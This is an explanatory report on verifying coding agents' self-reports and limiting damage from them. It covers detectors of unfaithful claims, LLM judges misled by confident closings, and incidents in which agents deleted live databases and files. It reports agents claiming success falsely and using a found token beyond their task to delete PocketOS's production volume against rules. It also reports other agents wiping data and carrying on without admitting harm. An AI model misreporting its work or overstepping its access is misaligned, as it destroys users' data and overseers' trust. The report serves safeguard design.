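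Their main measure is macro-F1. Precision is the share of a method's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The researchers calculated F1 once for unfaithful claims and once, in the same way, for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of both, so a method can't score well just by calling nearly everything faithful. For FaithDetector:

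```
F1, unfaithful claims = 2 × 0.9093 × 0.8698 / (0.9093 + 0.8698) = 0.889
F1, faithful claims   = 2 × 0.9667 × 0.9776 / (0.9667 + 0.9776) = 0.972
macro-F1              = (0.889 + 0.972) / 2                     = 0.931
```

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

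The difference in macro-F1 is 12.64 points (95% interval 9.71 to 15.49). The published rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful claims and raised about 42 false alarms, while the plain request missed about 195 and raised about 78.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the false claim, but the plain request did not. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that installing packages had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file. The researchers had accepted that claim, since a successful installation normally creates the file.

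FaithDetector checks only the transcript, so it can detect that no test ran after the last edit, but not that a test is too weak to expose a bug. The researchers also excluded from scoring any claim that the records could not confirm or refute, and developers most need help with those claims. They warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

### When a judge trusts a confident ending

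Many automated checks ask a language model to read a transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five such judges on 295 customer service conversations. In some of these, the agent had wrongly told the customer that a refund or booking had gone through. The paper used AUROC to measure how well the judges separated these false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

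The highest score for any judge under any prompt was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification did not help. Whatever the real outcome, the three judges he analysed rated conversations with confident endings as more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

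A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, so a coding team would need its own labelled examples.

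Advani also reports that judges reached only 0.54 on agents that write code to operate apps for email, payments and shopping. That figure is weak evidence about judges, because all the runs in that test had failed. The score measured whether judges separated failures the agent had reported as successes from failures it had admitted, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5.

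These judges are now old, but Im's study tested a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers had found 11 tasks in which the agent changed a customer's data against company policy. GPT-5.6 Sol judged six of these acceptable. When it also received the policy document, it caught all 11, but it rejected 40 of the 55 tasks that the agent had handled entirely correctly.

A rule that used no model also caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. It compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether a change took place. Someone has to know in advance whether the task calls for a change. The rule also doesn't check whether the change is correct, so it missed 25 tasks in which the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. A developer can use the same idea after asking an agent only to explain some code, because `git status` should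 then show no new changes.

### A second model that decides when the work is done

Some products use a separate judge during the session to decide whether the agent may stop. In VS Code's experimental Advanced Autopilot, the judge is a small model that reads a transcript of the chat, and Autopilot loops at most three times before it stops (*Visual Studio Code 1.124* release notes, 2026).

Claude Code's `/goal` command works similarly. The user types a condition, and after each turn a small model receives the condition and the conversation so far. It classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet, and gives a short reason. If there is more to do, that reason guides the agent's next turn.

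A separate judge can catch an agent that stops after half the work. But Claude Code's judge cannot run commands or open files, so it can only assess what the agent has put in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that a command's output can demonstrate, such as "`npm test` exits 0", and limits such as "no other test file is modified". If the condition for the web shop were "the discount bug is fixed", the judge would have to rely on the agent's account.

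Even the better condition can be met without any testing, because a command that runs no tests can also exit with 0. The judge also has no independent way to test a claim that the task is impossible, so it may end the run if the agent argues convincingly that no method can work. Neither company gives an error rate in its description of its judge, and Advani's results are a reason for caution about any judge that reads an agent's closing message.

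A stop hook can instead run a script that starts the tests itself, counts them, and keeps the agent working if any fail. No model interprets the result, but the script checks only what its author thought to include.

A developer can also ask a second agent, one that can run commands, to check the work. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests using a subagent with a fresh context for the final check, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the verdict. The subagent can start the application or open a file that the first agent skipped. But a fresh context does not give it different abilities, so it may repeat the first agent's mistake, as the checking agent did in the robot experiment.

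### What late discovery costs, and what checking costs

Yang and colleagues studied what happened after users challenged a false or unsupported claim. Dealing with the claim took an average of 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though the failing software may have annoyed them as much as the claim did.

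The minutes cover only the time in which the agent was responding or running tools, not the time users spent reading, testing and typing. They also cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted in a recorded session, which excludes a false claim that surfaces months later in a live system. However, some of the time went into work that the agent should have done anyway, and an earlier check would not have saved it.

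Explyt estimates that each of its checks takes less than a minute. At a minute per claim, checking every claim in a report from the FaithDetector test would take almost six minutes on average, or about five minutes for each unfaithful claim found. That is close to the median time for dealing with an unfaithful claim after a challenge, so checking every claim by hand saves little or no time when errors are small and found quickly.

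A claim needs more checking when somebody is about to act on it. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checks whose depth depends on the decision. An error in the count of pending tasks can be corrected later, but the team needs to check the claim "The fix is in the pull request" before releasing the software, because customers may be using a version without the fix by the time anyone finds the error.

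Developers can automate part of the routine. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that if an agent has no check it can run, the user becomes "the verification loop" and has to notice every mistake. Explyt's product manager uses a project rule that requires the agent to include the raw output of a check after every commit, file change, build or test run, and to say so first if the check failed or ran no tests. The agent may ignore the rule or invent the output, but if the output is missing, the developer knows immediately which claim to check.

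## What damage have agents done to real projects, and what limited it?

In three incidents from 2026, an agent deleted files or a live database that it had treated as disposable. Checking an agent's report may reveal such a loss, but it doesn't restore the data. How much the owners recovered depended mainly on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't access.

### April: the PocketOS database

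PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting service. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

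The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nobody at the company knew it could also delete data. The agent then sent Railway this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This account is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the instruction, which didn't identify the volume as staging or production.

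Several safeguards failed or were missing. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless asked. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its website kept them for 48 hours in case the user had made a mistake. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as responding, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But Railway's documentation described the immediate deletion. A Railway employee pointed this out in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer who needed data restored.

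Crane and Railway disagree about how broad Railway's tokens had to be. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the company already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens limit where they work, but not necessarily what they can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

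The backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept off-site copies in case of a disaster. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). As in the Replit case, the data had only seemed lost. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours.

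Railway's account confirms the request, the type of token and the recovery. Crane is the only source for the task, the credential mismatch and the rules given to the agent. Later retellings added errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent used an Amazon key, then found and deleted the backups too. In both first-hand accounts, it used a Railway token and sent one deletion request. The difference matters because an agent that looks for backups requires different precautions from a hosting service that deletes them along with the original.

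### July: a live database used as a scratch copy

The second incident involved a personal website. The public AI Incident Database dates it to 28 July (*Incident 1676*, 2026). The developer described it on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) reports the details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

While reworking the site's comparison pages, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent could explore the code, run commands, and repair the database's structure and content on its own.

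The project used Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. To work out what the structure should be, Prisma replayed all the migrations in a second, disposable database, known as the shadow database. The agent ran a command of this form, shortened here:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "<address of the live database>"
```

Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog). In this case it wiped the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated migrations. This affected all 22 tables, including those with user accounts and reviews. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them.

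The agent soon wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then accurately told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

We have only one person's account of what the developer asked for and allowed. The mechanism is better supported, because Prisma's documentation warns that using the live database's address as the shadow address might delete all the data. A warning was the only safeguard at that point. An approval prompt might not have helped much either, since "diff" normally means a harmless comparison.

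Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents. He writes that agents often override warnings, and that error messages include the option for doing so, such as `--force`. Madden is promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, but he accepts that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

### September: 48,000 files on Windows

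The third incident has the weakest evidence. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the developer later removed the post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, reports the claim as an allegation. No vendor's account supports the claim, so it depends on one person's post as retold by others.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. It completed most of its tasks, but one required it to rebuild a test environment. That environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place also appear in another. Here is an invented example:

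```
C:\options\test\data   ->   C:\options\live\data
```

Removing the link `test\data` leaves the live data intact, but a program that treats it as an ordinary folder and deletes everything inside deletes the live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written the cleanup script itself, and the script did not recognise the links.

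The agent evidently had write access to the live files as well as the test folder. The deletion also damaged the local Git data, and SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

Users report similar accidents with other vendors' agents. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says they asked OpenAI's Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. By this unverified account, Codex deleted 700 GB of files from across the drive.

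### What larger collections add

Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub's public issue pages. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and attacks, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in the rest. In 42% of all cases, the harm reached beyond the project. Among reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described a total or partial permanent loss, 31% described damage that was easy to repair, for example with Git, and 29% described damage that took considerable effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so the admission in July was unusual.

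Tang and colleagues found far less lasting damage when they graded their 16,118 episodes by severity.

| Worst consequence visible in the session | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% | 89.96% | 91.49% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% | 8.93% | 7.56% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
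| Could not be determined | 0.91% | 1.01% | 0.72% |

The 0.07% is only 11 episodes. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

Recovery depended strongly on where the damage occurred. The published percentages imply that damage was hard to reverse in one of 1,040 cases affecting code or the current task, four of 254 affecting the state of the project, such as its branches and deployments, and five of 49 affecting external systems. These counts are small, but they fit the three incidents, since code usually has a version history and an outside service may not.

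The severity grades are uncertain. A language model assigned them, and it matched the researchers' agreed grade in only 64 of 100 sampled cases. If just one in a thousand of the episodes it graded "effort or trust" were actually severe, the count of 11 would more than double.

Tang and colleagues also warn against reading the 90.50% as proof that agents are safe. In 91.49% of the cases where a session showed that a problem had been resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. The developers were following the work and stopped many errors before they spread, which they couldn't do if the agent were left to work alone overnight.

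The two studies differ so much mainly because of which cases they include. People are more likely to publicly report a lost drive than an edit they undid, so a 40% share of permanent losses applies to reported incidents, not to agents' mistakes in general.

For the same reason, a collection of incidents cannot give a rate. Calculating one requires the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened and the share of incidents that victims report, and nobody knows either. Suppose the 158 confirmed incidents came from 15.8 million sessions, an invented figure. The rate would be one incident in 100,000 sessions if every victim had posted a report, but one in 1,000 if only one victim in a hundred had.

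Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference could come from how many people use each product or where they post complaints.

Incident catalogues add further distortions. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so repeats may not raise its count. Its entry on the July incident lists three reports of a single event, the developer's post and two articles. Entries can also go out of date. The AI-generated summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

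Tang and colleagues report the total number of sessions, so their 11 severe episodes can be expressed as a rate of about one per 1,870 sessions. But the developers they studied were early adopters, who may not be typical. The study also misses any loss that the developer did not mention in the chat, and someone who has just lost a database may well leave the chat to call the hosting company.

### What limits a loss whatever the agent believes

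None of the measures in the table depend on the agent's judgement or honesty, or on a person spotting a dangerous command in a prompt, which most people fail to do. The verdicts are inferences from the accounts above, since nobody can rerun the incidents.

| Measure | PocketOS | July database | September files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | No help with the data | Restores code and migrations, not content | Would have saved committed files, given a remote copy | The agent cannot tidy up shared history |
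| Backups out of reach | Restored the data | Restored part of it | Would have restored most files | Storage, and changes made since the last backup |
| Narrow credentials | Would have helped if the token could not delete | A read-only account would have prevented it | Little help, since it used ordinary file access | The agent has to stop when it needs more |
| Separate test and live systems | Existed, but one token reached both | Would have prevented it | Links connected the two | A second system, and less realistic tests |
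| Sandbox | Could have hidden the token or blocked Railway | Could have blocked the live database | Could have protected the live folder | Some legitimate commands fail |

**Version control** takes away almost none of an agent's capability, but it covers less than people may assume. Zhong and colleagues note that Git tracks only selected files in one project. It misses files elsewhere on the machine and those the user has told it to ignore, which often include secrets and large files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. A copy on a server protects that history if the agent's credentials let it add commits but not delete or overwrite old ones.

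**Backups** do not restrict the agent's work, but they help only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume, and Madden mentions another case in which an agent deleted a hosted database and its snapshots. Railway's 48-hour delay works like a short-lived backup when a whole volume is deleted, but it would not help if a tool emptied the tables and left the volume in place, as happened to the Supabase database in July.

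**Narrow credentials** can reduce an agent's capability more. With a read-only account, the agent in July could have inspected the database and proposed repairs, but the developer would have had to apply them. Limiting the credentials given to an agent is also not enough, because the agent in the PocketOS case used one it had found. An agent effectively has the access granted by any token in a file it can read.

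**Separate test and live systems** only limit damage if the agent can't cross from one to the other. PocketOS had a staging environment and the project in September had a test folder, but a token gave access beyond the first and a set of links led out of the second. Full separation means paying for a second database and filling it with realistic data. It also makes some faults harder for the agent to find, because they appear only with live data or live traffic.

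**Sandboxes** could have interrupted all three chains under certain conditions. At PocketOS, the sandbox would have had to hide the file with the token or block Railway's address, which the agent might have needed for legitimate work on staging. In September, it would have had to check each file's real location, not the path through the link. Sandboxes that blocked too much or too little were a factor in 41 of the 290 reports. Some stopped test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. The harness then repeatedly offered to rerun commands outside the sandbox, which pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

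### The same agent on a branch and on a live database

The expected loss from a task is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes a destructive mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and that each completed task saves the web shop's owner $40 in programmer's time.

| What the agent can change | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss per task |
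|---|---|---|
| A Git branch, with the original on a server | $50 to discard the branch and start again | 0.001 × $50 = $0.05 |
| The live database, with no separate backup | $200,000 in lost orders and customers | 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 |
| The live database, with hourly backups out of reach | $5,000 for the outage and the missing hour | 0.001 × $5,000 = $5 |

The owner gains almost the full $40 per task when the agent works on the branch, but loses an average of $160 per task when it works on the unprotected database, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases. With backups, giving the agent access to the database is profitable on average, at least when deletion is the only risk counted.

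A more reliable agent would also lower the expected loss. With the unprotected database, it would have to make fewer than one destructive mistake in 5,000 tasks for the savings to outweigh that loss. The owner would find this hard to confirm, because being 95% confident of a rate that low takes about 15,000 tasks without a destructive mistake. The owner can measure the loss from a discarded branch more easily, by discarding one.

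The calculation doesn't account for the chance that a $200,000 loss would close the shop. An owner in that position should refuse the risk even if the average looks favourable. The figures also cover only destructive mistakes, so the owner has to estimate the cost of leaked customer data separately.
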